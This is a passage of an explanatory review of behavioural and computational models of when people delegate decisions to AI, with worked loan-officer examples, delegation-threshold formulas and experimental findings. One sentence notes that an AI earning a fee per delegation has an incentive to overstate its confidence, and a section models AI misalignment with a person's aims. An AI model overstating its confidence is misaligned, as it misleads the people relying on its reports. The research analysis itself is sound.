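# How people choose between delegating a decision to an AI and deciding themselves: behavioural and computational models

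## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI, and how the choice is observed

Delegating a decision to an AI means letting the AI's output settle a question that a person would otherwise settle. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human–computer interaction study when people do this, and some write formulas that predict it. The AI in their experiments is often a simple one, such as an image classifier or a small neural network that outputs a probability. Sometimes the experimenters use a script of prepared answers instead of an AI.

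Suppose a loan officer must approve or refuse a small business's application, and has an AI that predicts whether the applicant will default. In outright delegation, she hands the decision to the AI before seeing what it will decide. In an accept-or-reject choice, she reads the AI's suggestion and then decides whether to adopt it. She can also decide alone. Reliance means acting on the AI's output, either by delegating outright or by adopting its suggestion.

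Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, describe a Chinese lender that has tried all three arrangements. From 2016 to 2020, its officers decided alone. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI processed every application without human involvement. Since then, the AI has recommended whether to approve each loan, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term, and an officer has made the final decision after interviewing the applicant online for about half an hour. The company, not the officers, chose each arrangement, whereas models in this field mostly concern one person's choice in each case. Loan decisions are also a familiar task in laboratory studies. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 studies and listed loan approval and loan risk among the tasks.

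### Delegation and consultation

A loan officer who asks an AI what usually goes wrong with restaurant loans, and then decides for herself, has consulted it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, distinguish consultation from delegation by who has authority over the decision. A person who consults an AI takes information or ideas from it and keeps full control of the outcome, while a person who delegates lets the AI's answer stand without revision. Their everyday examples of delegation are inline code suggestions and the sentence completions in email and word processors, which a user adopts or dismisses with one action.

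On that definition, accepting a suggestion already on the screen counts as delegation. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reserves the word for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison of alternatives or little thought. An officer who accepts the AI's suggestion after going through the accounts herself has delegated in the first sense but probably not in the second. The difference is verification, the effort a person spends checking an output before acting on it. A "delegation rate" in one study may therefore be an acceptance rate in another, and interpreting it requires knowing what the participants could see when they chose.

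An AI can also influence decisions that people make themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which compares the advisors people pick to consult, to draft for them and to act on their behalf, cites evidence that AI suggestions can change what people write and the opinions they express even when they have final approval.

### The four outcomes

A person shown an AI's suggestion can accept or reject it. Accepting a wrong suggestion is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

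In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) counted all four outcomes. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a face-recognition model that was right in 92.5% of cases. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions when the advice was visible from the start. Kokje and colleagues report the two error figures, and the other two follow by subtraction.

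| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate acceptance: 86.9% | Underreliance: 5.6% |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance: 2.1% | Appropriate rejection: 5.4% |

Participants rejected about 6% of the right suggestions and accepted about 28% of the wrong ones. Underreliance still caused more errors overall, but only because wrong suggestions were rare. Reporting errors as a share of all decisions rather than as a share of the wrong suggestions can therefore change whether underreliance or overreliance looks like the bigger problem.

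In lending, unlike in face matching, part of the table stays blank, because nobody finds out whether an applicant the officer refused would have repaid.

The four outcomes also leave out the unaided decision, the one the person would have made without the AI. Suppose the officer would have approved a bad loan on her own, the AI also recommends approval, and she approves it. This counts as overreliance, although the AI didn't change her decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten count outcomes this way. Another ten use a stricter pair of measures, limited to cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's suggestion. The first is how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and the second is how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. Both require a record of the unaided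 decision.

### The AI's confidence and the person's own

Many AI systems attach a probability to each suggestion. If the officer's AI puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 80%, that figure is calibrated when about 80% of applicants with that score repay. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) give the example of a miscalibrated weather model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time.

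Self-confidence is a person's estimate of the probability that her own decision is right. The officer might put hers at 70% for this applicant, though this estimate, like the AI's stated confidence, can be badly calibrated. The delegation threshold is the probability of AI success above which delegating has the higher expected payoff. It depends on her own chance of being right and on what is at stake. She can compare the AI's stated confidence with that threshold.

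Nizri and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict rain and loan repayment, and showed different participants different versions of the resulting probabilities. For the loan model, calibration cut the average gap between stated and actual frequencies from about 6 percentage points to under 1. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer into line with the predictions, but a further correction did. It altered the calibrated numbers to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than stated and low ones as higher. For example, if people treat a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the corrected display shows 90% when the calibrated figure is 80%. Participants' ratings of their trust in the model did not differ between versions. The result concerns how closely people followed the predictions, not how well they decided.

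### Answer first, then see the advice

In the most common experimental setup, the participant decides alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and may revise the decision. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this setup, and four show the advice from the start (some use both). *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used it for loan decisions. Participants read an applicant's profile of eleven features, judged whether the applicant was creditworthy, and could change their judgment after seeing the AI's prediction.

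This design appeals to researchers because they can see the person's unaided decision and every switch. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that they can also calculate how well an ideal combination of the person's answer and the AI's would have done. That benchmark matters most for research on complementarity, where human and AI together perform better than either does alone.

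However, making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may change how they treat it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites findings that this order reduces overreliance and that showing the AI's recommendation first makes people faster and more confident. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) says that holding the advice back may increase underreliance.

One direct comparison found little difference between showing people an AI's advice from the start and showing it after they had given their own answer. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, had people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three image classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, and more accurate. Participants using these classifiers reached 57%, 62% and 68% accuracy respectively when the advice was visible from the start,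 and 56%, 61% and 65% when they answered first. The analysis found no evidence of a real difference between the two orders. But participants were recognising everyday objects and learned the correct answer after every image, so the result may not hold for someone like a loan officer, who may wait a year to learn that she was wrong.

### Advice shown from the start

Most workplaces do not ask people to decide on their own first, because showing the AI's recommendation at once saves time. At the lender that Chen and colleagues studied, for example, the officer has the AI's report before she meets the applicant. Her unaided decision is therefore never observed. When she agrees with the AI, the record is the same whether she followed it or reached the same view by herself.

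A little arithmetic shows how much this hides. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the officer would have agreed with the AI anyway, and *s* the probability that she switches to the AI's answer when she would have disagreed. If she never moves away from the AI once they agree, the agreement that researchers observe is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

Suppose an officer agrees with the AI in 85% of cases. If she would have agreed in 80% regardless (*a* = 0.80), then *s* is 0.25 and she mostly keeps to her own view. If she would have agreed in only 50% (*a* = 0.50), then *s* is 0.70 and she mostly defers to the AI. Agreement data alone can't distinguish these two cases, however much is collected, so researchers also need outside evidence about *a*.

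Kokje and colleagues' experiment suggests that *a* can be very large. In one condition, participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their answer. Their unaided answers matched 89% of the AI's correct predictions. When participants saw the AI's advice from the start, they agreed with about 94% of its correct predictions, so nearly all of the apparent acceptance would have happened without the advice. Researchers who cannot collect a first answer must estimate it, for instance with a decision proxy, a model trained to output a person's unaided decision.

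Kokje and colleagues also let participants request the AI's prediction, which they did in about 27% of trials. Participants followed the prediction more often when they had requested it than when it was shown by default, probably because they requested it when they were unsure. A request suggests that the person is in doubt, but these trials again have no first answer to compare with the final one.

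### Handing over without seeing the output

When a person chooses whether to delegate a decision outright, she has no particular answer to inspect, so she relies on what she expects of the AI in general or in this kind of case. Her choice therefore measures those expectations more cleanly than a choice made after seeing the AI's answer. But researchers cannot tell from it whether she would have caught a mistake, and when she delegates, they usually have no record of her own decision.

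Experiments on delegation are scarce. A review by Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, found delegation in only a small fraction of the interaction sequences it covered, according to Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026). For their own study, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti and colleagues asked 56 engineering students to inspect answers to questions about short videos. Some answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, some contained planted errors, and some were correct answers that the students believed to be an AI's. After each answer, the students said what they would do with a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and verify its output in 58.7% of 392 trials, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. Even when students gave the system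 one of the two highest trust ratings, they kept some control in 79% of their choices. However, the students were only stating intentions, and their choices neither saved them time nor made them answerable for errors.

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) recorded actual delegation in software where people could either click through a task themselves or ask an assistant to do it. One group was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Some members used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, and on average the group used it only modestly more than people without that instruction. Each successful request replaced a series of clicks, so a count of requests understates how much work people delegated.

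### Logs of real use

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists simulated AIs, low stakes and short time spans as weaknesses of laboratory studies. Using a simulated AI matters more than it may seem, because a real AI tends to err on some of the same cases as people do, and a simulation in which researchers choose where the errors fall does not reproduce that overlap.

Records of ordinary use avoid these problems. Chen and colleagues examined a lender's files from 2024, with real money at risk, and found that the AI had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved. This figure is not a general rate of overriding. The company had brought officers back because its AI was refusing too many applicants, and the sample contains only approved loans, so it leaves out applicants whom the AI would have accepted but officers turned down.

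AI developers hold much larger logs. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that "directive" conversations, in which users hand over complete tasks, had risen from 27% to 39% of the total. In the next report, Anthropic found that collaborative conversations had grown to just over half of those on its chat service. These swings may reflect changes in people's habits or in who was using the service. Anthropic (2026) noted an influx of more casual users from around February. Such logs also don't normally show whether the output was right, what the user would have done alone, or whether the user checked the answer elsewhere before using it.

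A single label per conversation can also miss how users delegate within it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often, so it is hard to say whether they delegate more or less than beginners.

Chiatti and colleagues propose delegation traces for this purpose, but have not yet built or tested the method. A trace describes one stretch of work by its scope (how much the person handed over, and how central it was), its oversight (what she inspected or revised afterwards) and its recovery (whether she noticed a problem and took control back). For the loan officer, the scope might be the income check alone or the entire decision. The three have to be considered together, because a broad handover with a prompt recovery may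 be better supervised than a narrow one that nobody checks.

### What a choice model takes in and gives out

A choice model is a formula, fitted to records like these, that gives the probability that a person delegates a decision or accepts the AI's suggestion. Its inputs are things that might sway the person, such as the AI's stated confidence, the person's self-confidence, the AI's past accuracy and the features of the case. An acceptance probability of 0.7 means that the person would accept in about 70 of 100 such situations. The model's aim is to predict the choice rather than to improve joint accuracy, so it can predict perfectly even when an officer repeatedly accepts bad suggestions.

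The model that Tejeda and colleagues fitted to their image experiment has a simple core, a table for each person that gives the probability of switching to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The table has 36 entries, one for each combination of three levels of self-confidence, four levels of AI confidence and three classifiers. People switched most readily when their own confidence was low and the classifier's was high. They also gave more weight to the more accurate classifiers, although nobody had told them how accurate each one was.

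## Comparing the AI's expected result with one's own

Tejeda and colleagues found roughly the pattern of switching that would result if people compared their expected gain from deciding themselves with their expected gain from delegating, and chose the larger.

### The delegation threshold

Say that a right decision on a loan application is worth *r* to the officer and a wrong one is worth nothing. If she decides herself, she spends effort *e* and is right with probability *q*. If she delegates, she pays *c*, which might be a fee or the time it takes to upload the file, and the AI is right with probability *p*. Her expected payoff is *qr* − *e* if she decides and *pr* − *c* if she delegates, so she should delegate when

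*pr* − *c* > *qr* − *e*.

Adding *c* to both sides and dividing by *r* gives

*p* > *q* − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. It equals her own chance of being right minus the ratio of the effort she saves to the value of a right decision. So an AI less accurate than she is can still be worth using if it saves her enough effort.

If *r* = 10, *e* = 4 and *c* = 1, delegating saves her 3, which is 0.3 of the value of a right decision. The threshold is 0.7 if she is always right (*q* = 1) and 0.6 if she is right 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9). In the second case, delegating to an AI that is right 60% of the time gives her an expected payoff of 5, the same as deciding herself.

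Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, use the version for a person who never fails. Their example is a software engineer who can write a feature herself, reliably but at some cost, or pay less for a coding agent that may get it wrong. They set *r* = 1, *e* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.6.

The answer also depends on when the officer chooses. Once she has worked through the file, she cannot recover the effort. If the AI's suggestion is also already on the screen, *e* and *c* no longer affect her choice, and in a yes-or-no decision she should adopt a suggestion that contradicts her own answer only if *p* > *q*. With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, she should delegate before she opens the file but keep her own answer after she has worked through it. Both choices are correct, though they may look inconsistent in the records.

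### When errors carry a penalty

So far a wrong decision has cost the officer only the missed reward. Suppose that every error also brings a penalty *L*, whoever makes it. Deciding herself is now worth *qr* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *e*, delegating is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*, and the rule becomes

*p* > *q* − (*e* − *c*)/(*r* + *L*).

With a penalty of 20, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9 for the officer who never fails, and from 0.6 to 0.8 for the one who is right 90% of the time. As the penalty grows, the saved effort counts for less, so the AI's accuracy must be closer to the officer's own before she delegates.

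The comparison can also separate different kinds of error. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, worked out an expected-value criterion for choosing between a human and a machine to detect failures. It gives misses and false alarms separate probabilities and costs, and accounts for how often failures occur. In lending, a miss is approving a loan to someone who defaults, and a false alarm is refusing someone who would have repaid.

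Comparing the AI's accuracy with one's own is enough only if all errors cost about the same. Suppose 10% of loan applicants would default, each default costs the lender $5,000, and each good customer turned away costs $500. A loan officer misses 20% of the defaulters and refuses 10% of the good applicants, while the AI misses 40% and refuses 2%. The AI is right in 94.2% of cases and the officer in 89%, but the AI's errors cost an average of $209 per application and hers cost $145. She should therefore decide herself unless delegating saves more than $64 of work per application.

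### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray found a similar rule by observing the operators of automated plants. They reported in 1994 that operators tended to leave a process on automatic control when their trust in the automation exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to take over when it did not.

This resembles the threshold rule when delegating saves no effort. When *e* = *c*, the fraction disappears and the rule becomes *p* > *q*, where trust corresponds to *p* and self-confidence to *q*. The match is loose because the operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence in these studies are not probabilities.

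The earliest evidence came from a simulated pasteurization plant with three automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, asked operators to rate their trust and self-confidence as they worked, and recorded when they used each controller. A statistical model with trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use. Trust fell over several trials after a fault. Operators with the same trust and self-confidence could still choose differently because of their personal biases, which matched their general attitudes towards automation.

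The trust rule has no term for effort, and later work suggests that it needs one. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation, one in a simulated warehouse and two in a task of detecting hostile ships. In all three, use was related to the difference between trust and self-confidence. Making the warehouse task harder did not change how much people used the automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either. The first ship experiment had four levels of difficulty, and use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the last experiment, perceived workload also influenced use, which is roughly what the *e* in the threshold formula would predict.

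Patton also reviewed earlier studies and found that trust and use do not correlate strongly. This would make sense if people compare their trust in an AI with their confidence in themselves. Someone who trusts an AI a great deal but trusts herself more would decide alone, so her trust in the AI would not reliably predict whether she uses it.

### A preference that resists switching

Operators seldom switch every time the two ratings cross, as they would if they followed the trust rule exactly. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, examined data from 24 people running a simulated orange juice pasteurizer. The participants could switch at any moment, but they mostly used automatic control for either all or none of a four-minute trial.

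Gao and Lee explain this with decision field theory, a psychological model in which a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to produce a choice. In their version, the operator holds a belief about how capable the automation is and another about how capable she is by hand. She moves each belief part of the way towards the performance she observes. Her trust then moves part of the way towards her belief about the automation:

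*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*) + noise.

Here *T*(*n*) is her trust at step *n*, *B*(*n*) is her belief about the automation, and *s*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust follows belief. Self-confidence follows her belief about her own ability in the same way. Her preference for the automation is trust minus self-confidence. She switches to automatic control only when this preference rises above a margin *θ*, and back to manual control only when it falls below −*θ*. In between, she keeps her current mode.

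Gao and Lee set *s* at 0.5 and *θ* at 0.27. Suppose an operator's preference is 0.30 when a fault occurs, and she now rates the automation's capability 0.40 below her own. Without noise, her preference falls to −0.05, about −0.23 and then −0.31 over the next three steps. She takes over at the third step, when her preference passes −0.27, although her self-confidence has exceeded her trust since the first.

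The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the operators' use of automatic control, depending on the order of the faults and on whether the operators heard sounds linked to the state of the plant. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's six parameters to fit the same data, so the model would probably predict new operators' behaviour less accurately.

Gao and Lee's tests of individual parameters are more informative. In the condition where the model's fit was 79%, removing the margin that people must cross before they switch cut the fit to 6%. The fit was still 77% when trust and self-confidence followed belief immediately, and 80% when belief followed observed performance immediately. The data therefore strongly favour the margin. They are much weaker evidence that belief, trust and self-confidence change gradually, although Gao and Lee removed only one source of delay at a time.

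The model also distinguishes automation that a person can watch at any time from automation that she can judge only while using it. Gao and Lee's examples are radar, which an air traffic controller can watch without acting on it, and a photocopier's automatic sorter. In their simulations, operators returned to the first kind sooner after a fault had ended. With the second kind, they tended to stay on manual control because they could not see that the automation had recovered. A person can likewise keep watching an AI whose suggestions are always displayed, but a loan officer who delegates decisions outright and stops after a bad month may never learn that the AI has improved.

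### Alignment, accuracy and reach

All of these rules assume that the person and the AI agree on what counts as a good result. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues drop that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025). In their account, the value of delegating depends on the AI's accuracy, its alignment (how closely its aims match the person's) and its reach (the decisions and actions open to it). The person is uncertain about all three, and she should delegate if she expects the AI to get a better result, by her own standards, than she would.

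In one example, Alice may open a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob, who stands for the AI, first learns one amount that the box does not contain. But he weighs amounts by their square roots, so a $400 loss is only four times as bad to him as a $25 loss. If he can rule out $25, for instance, he opens the box even though the three remaining amounts average −$25.

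Alice can expect about $22.90 if Bob decides for her, compared with about $29.20 if he shared her aims. His misalignment costs her roughly $6, but she still does better than she would alone because he knows something she does not. Herrmann and colleagues then add a $50 fee and conclude that she should still delegate, using a score that counts avoided losses as gains. In expected dollars, the fee is more than twice what she gains from delegating, so by that measure she should decide herself.

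In a slightly different case, Alice does better by deciding herself. The box now holds −5, 3 or 8, and she always opens it, for an expected payoff of 2. Bob again learns one amount that is not in the box, which would raise her expected payoff to 2.33 if he shared her aims. But half the time he values opening the box at 4 more than it is worth to her, and otherwise at 3 less. Her expected payoff from delegating is then 1.92, because the misalignment slightly outweighs the benefit of his information.

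Wider reach can justify delegating even to someone with the same aims and no better information. In a third example, Alice has access to three boxes, and choosing one at random gives her an expected payoff of 0.67. Bob has access to those three and two better ones, so his expected payoff from a random choice is 1.90. Wider reach can also do harm. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations as a situation that an AI might bring about but a person would not.

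The threshold formula can account for both ideas. Misalignment lowers *p*, because only answers that are right by the person's standards count as successes. Reach changes the value of a success. For example, the loan officer's AI might be able to offer terms that she cannot, making a success through the AI worth 15 instead of 10. If her *q* is 0.9, the threshold then drops from 0.6 to 0.4.

Being willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI is far more demanding. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that, even with shared aims, it requires "total trust", meaning that whenever the person learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* herself. Herrmann and colleagues show that when aims may differ, she must also agree with the AI's ranking of actions once she knows its beliefs and aims. If she would then rank even one pair of actions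 the other way, there is a possible choice that she would be worse off delegating than making herself. Its two options match the disputed pair when the AI has those beliefs and aims, and are identical to each other otherwise. She doesn't need such agreement to delegate a limited range of decisions, such as small business loans.

Their example of a limited range is a bet on rain. Alice thinks rain has a 50% chance, and the AI will put it at either 60% or 40%. She also thinks the AI is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. Whatever the odds of the bet, she does at least as well by delegating as by relying on her own guess. But she would do better still if she could see the AI's forecast and then decide herself, because at 60% she would accept some bets that the AI would turn down.

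### Learning by trial

Someone who does not know how accurate or well aligned an AI is could try it and record the results. Herrmann and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler's problem of finding out which slot machine pays best. In each round, the person either delegates or decides herself, sees the payoff, and updates her average for that option. The researchers tested an algorithm that adds a bonus to each average, larger for the option with fewer tries, and picks the option with the higher total. In preliminary simulations, it settled on the better option as long as payoffs did not vary too much. Because of the bonus, the person occasionally retries an option she has abandoned, so she would eventually notice that a faulty AI had recovered.

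Trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Suppose an AI saves the officer 3 on every decision but causes a loss of 10,000 once in every 1,000. The failures lose an average of 10 per decision, so delegating loses 7 per decision overall. After 100 decisions, about 90% of users will have seen only savings, and the rest will have suffered the loss at least once. For one-off or high-impact decisions, Herrmann and colleagues recommend calculating the expected value in advance. That calculation needs an estimate of how often the rare failure happens, which has to come from testing or from other people's experience.

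### How well the rule describes what people do

The rule predicts the direction of people's choices well. In controlled simulations, Biswas and colleagues found that people delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in themselves. Each factor had an effect when the analysis included both, and the belief about the AI had the larger one. Self-confidence did not reliably predict people's first choice, made before they had any experience of the task, but this test is weaker because it uses only one choice per person.

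The formula predicts less well when people will switch. Taken literally, it implies that everyone decides alone just below the threshold and delegates just above it. In practice, the change is more gradual, and there is a bias even when trust equals self-confidence. Gao and Lee fitted a curve to their simulated operators that resembles the curves from earlier studies of people. On this curve, the probability of using automatic control is about 61% when trust equals self-confidence, 95% when trust is 0.5 higher, and 11% when it is 0.5 lower. Gao and Lee consider expected-value calculations like Sheridan and Parasuraman's useful guidance for designers, but not a description of how people actually decide.

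People also have to guess some of the inputs. The officer knows roughly what her time is worth and what the AI costs, but she cannot look up *p* for the case in front of her. In Arghal and colleagues' model, she sees how the AI performed only if she delegated, and an AI that earns a fee each time she delegates has an incentive to overstate its confidence.

Her own *q* may be the harder of the two to judge, and any error in it shifts the threshold by the same amount. With *r* = 10, *e* = 4 and *c* = 1, an officer who is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time applies a threshold of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.4. She therefore turns down an AI with *p* = 0.5, which has an expected payoff of 4, and decides alone for an expected payoff of 3. Misjudging the saved effort by 1 would move the threshold by only 0.1.

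An experiment with a real image classifier suggests that people go wrong at this step. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people sorted photographs into one of ten categories or delegated them to GoogLeNet Inception v3, a neural network that performs at least as well as people on such tasks. The researchers taught some of the 902 participants in the two main studies to answer if they were certain and delegate if they were not. This rule requires no estimate of *p*, because a person who would get an image wrong anyway loses nothing by delegating it.

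Participants followed the rule consistently and showed little or no aversion to the AI, but their results improved only slightly. They were often certain of wrong answers and unsure of right ones. Delegation worked much better when the AI passed images to people. The combined result was then better than the AI's alone, even when the people were weak classifiers. The AI gave each answer a score that approximated the answer's chance of being right, whereas the participants had only their own sense of certainty.

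## What people believe about the AI's accuracy and their own

To apply the delegation threshold, a person has to estimate the AI's chance of being right and her own. She judges the AI by what she has seen it do and by her assumptions about AIs in general. People make systematic mistakes in these estimates, and the mistakes affect what they delegate because people act on their beliefs about the AI rather than on the AI's true accuracy.

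### Learning from right and wrong answers

Suppose the loan officer thinks her AI is right 80% of the time, and is about as confident in that estimate as if she had seen it get eight applications right and two wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given new evidence, then amounts to keeping a tally. After one wrong answer, the tally is eight right and three wrong, so her belief should fall from 0.80 to 8/11, or about 0.73. If she updates by only half as much as she should, it falls to about 0.76.

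In general, if her belief is *m* and is worth *n* observations, the next result should move it by

(*f* − *m*)/(*n* + 1),

where *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A firmer belief moves less. If the officer's 80% rested on 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the same error would lower it only to 0.79.

The formula also shows why an error can justifiably change a belief more than a success does. From a belief of 0.80 worth ten observations, a wrong answer subtracts 0.073 and a right answer adds only 0.018. An officer who reacts four times as strongly to an error can therefore be treating the AI fairly, because an error is more informative when she expects the AI to be right.

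Biswas and colleagues compared people with this rule. They recruited 240 American adults, who made 7,200 choices in three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. Either way, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. The AI was a script that gave right answers in 30% of grammar rounds, 60% of travel rounds and 90% of picture rounds. Participants also said how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

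To apply the formula, the researchers needed to know how firmly each participant held her starting belief. They asked how accurate she would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The officer in the example would say 0.82 and 0.73. The gap between the two answers equals 1/(*n* + 1), so a gap of 0.09 means that her starting belief carries as much weight as ten observations.

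Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only 47% to 52% as much as the rule required. At that rate, an officer who starts with an estimate of 0.80 for the AI's accuracy and then sees it get three out of ten answers right would lower her estimate to about 0.68 instead of 0.55, and would still delegate to an AI that is wrong most of the time.

The benchmark comes from participants' own predictions, so the finding means roughly that they reacted half as much as they had said they would. They may have learned too slowly, or they may have overestimated how much one result would sway them. Many answers to the hypothetical questions were also careless, which would push the estimate below 100%. The strictest analysis excluded answers that made no sense, such as a prediction that a belief would rise after an error, and kept fewer than half of the rounds.

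Before seeing the AI do anything, participants differed a good deal in how accurate they expected it to be. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, they expected its accuracy to be about 8 percentage points higher. Those who scored higher on AI literacy also expected slightly higher accuracy.

### How belief and self-confidence affect delegation

Biswas and colleagues give conflicting summaries of whether self-confidence predicted delegation. They write in the introduction that it did not once the analysis included beliefs about the AI, but in the abstract that it did. Their detailed results support the abstract. The table shows how much the log-odds of delegating changed as each rating went from 0 to 100.

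| Analysis | Self-confidence | Belief in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief only | – | +1.82 |
| Self-confidence only | −1.12 | – |
| Both together | −1.54 | +1.92 |
| Self-confidence only, first round of each task | −0.23 | – |

In terms of probability, someone who delegates half the time would delegate about 59% of the time if her belief in the AI's accuracy rose by 20 points, and about 42% if her self-confidence rose by 20 points. If both rose by 20 points, the two effects would nearly cancel and she would delegate about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected if she only compared the AI's accuracy with her own.

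Self-confidence has a larger effect in the joint analysis than on its own. This happens when people who rate themselves highly also tend to rate the AI highly, so each rating partly hides the other's effect. Biswas and colleagues call belief the dominant influence, but the gap between 1.92 and 1.54 is small given standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34. The first-round effect could still be as large as the others, because its standard error is 0.62.

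Belief affected delegation most in the grammar task and least in the picture task. Even when participants stated the same belief in the AI, they delegated more in the travel and picture tasks than in the grammar task, so the two ratings do not fully explain their choices.

### Carrying a belief from one task to another

People may carry their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task, such as editing text, to another, such as planning a journey. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants whose belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, on average. The researchers regard this as a mistake, because the AI's accuracy in one task had no bearing on its accuracy in another. But participants could not know that. They seemed to be dealing with a single AI, and anyone who thinks an AI good at one task tends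 to be good at others should carry over part of what they have learned.

It is also unclear how much of the 3 to 4 points is due to learning. Someone who is optimistic about AI in general will finish one task and begin the next believing the AI is highly accurate, whatever happened in between. When the researchers compared each person only with herself, the estimate fell to 0.4 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This estimate is probably too low, because each person changed tasks only twice.

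The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test of whether beliefs carry over from one task to the next. Participants who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right began the next task roughly 5 points more optimistic than those who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. Because the order was random, at least some of this carry-over is real.

In an earlier experiment, errors in one task sometimes had the opposite effect on delegation in another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play a farmer who forecasts how much water two invented crops need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants received a tip to watch the wind and ignore the temperature. For the hard crop, they had to find the pattern themselves. They studied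 20 past rounds that showed the AI's errors for each crop, then practised for ten more with feedback. In each of the ten paid rounds, they made a forecast for each crop and then chose whether to replace it with the AI's forecast, without seeing the AI's forecast first.

The AI was a formula that, in some conditions, made the best possible forecasts for both crops. In others, the researchers added large errors to its forecasts for one crop but not the other. If people judge the AI separately for each crop, which Erlei and colleagues call choice independence, errors on one crop should not change how often they delegate for the other.

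The AI's errors on the hard crop made participants less likely to delegate the easy one. Delegation of the easy crop fell from 46% to 35% when the weather added a little noise to every round, and from 52% to 41% when most rounds had no noise and a few had a lot. The AI's forecasts for the easy crop were equally good throughout, and far better than most participants' own.

Errors on the easy crop did not have this effect on the hard one. With constant noise, delegation of the hard crop was 78% without the errors and 73% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With rare noise, the errors raised delegation from 71% to 82%, which Erlei and colleagues did not expect. Most of the AI's forecasts for the hard crop were exactly right in that condition, and perhaps they looked more impressive next to its consistent errors on the easy one.

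In Biswas and colleagues' study, people started a new task with no evidence of how well the AI performed it, so they had reason to judge the AI by its performance in the last task. Erlei and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had a separate record for each crop and still let one affect the other.

### Generalising from one question to another

Even within a subject, nobody can test an AI on every question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people predict an AI's performance on questions they haven't tested. They define a human generalisation function, which takes one question and the AI's answer to it, and gives the person's belief that the AI will answer another question correctly.

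In one study, people estimated how likely an unnamed large language model was to get a question right, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The 18,972 examples cover 79 tasks from two standard tests, with subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

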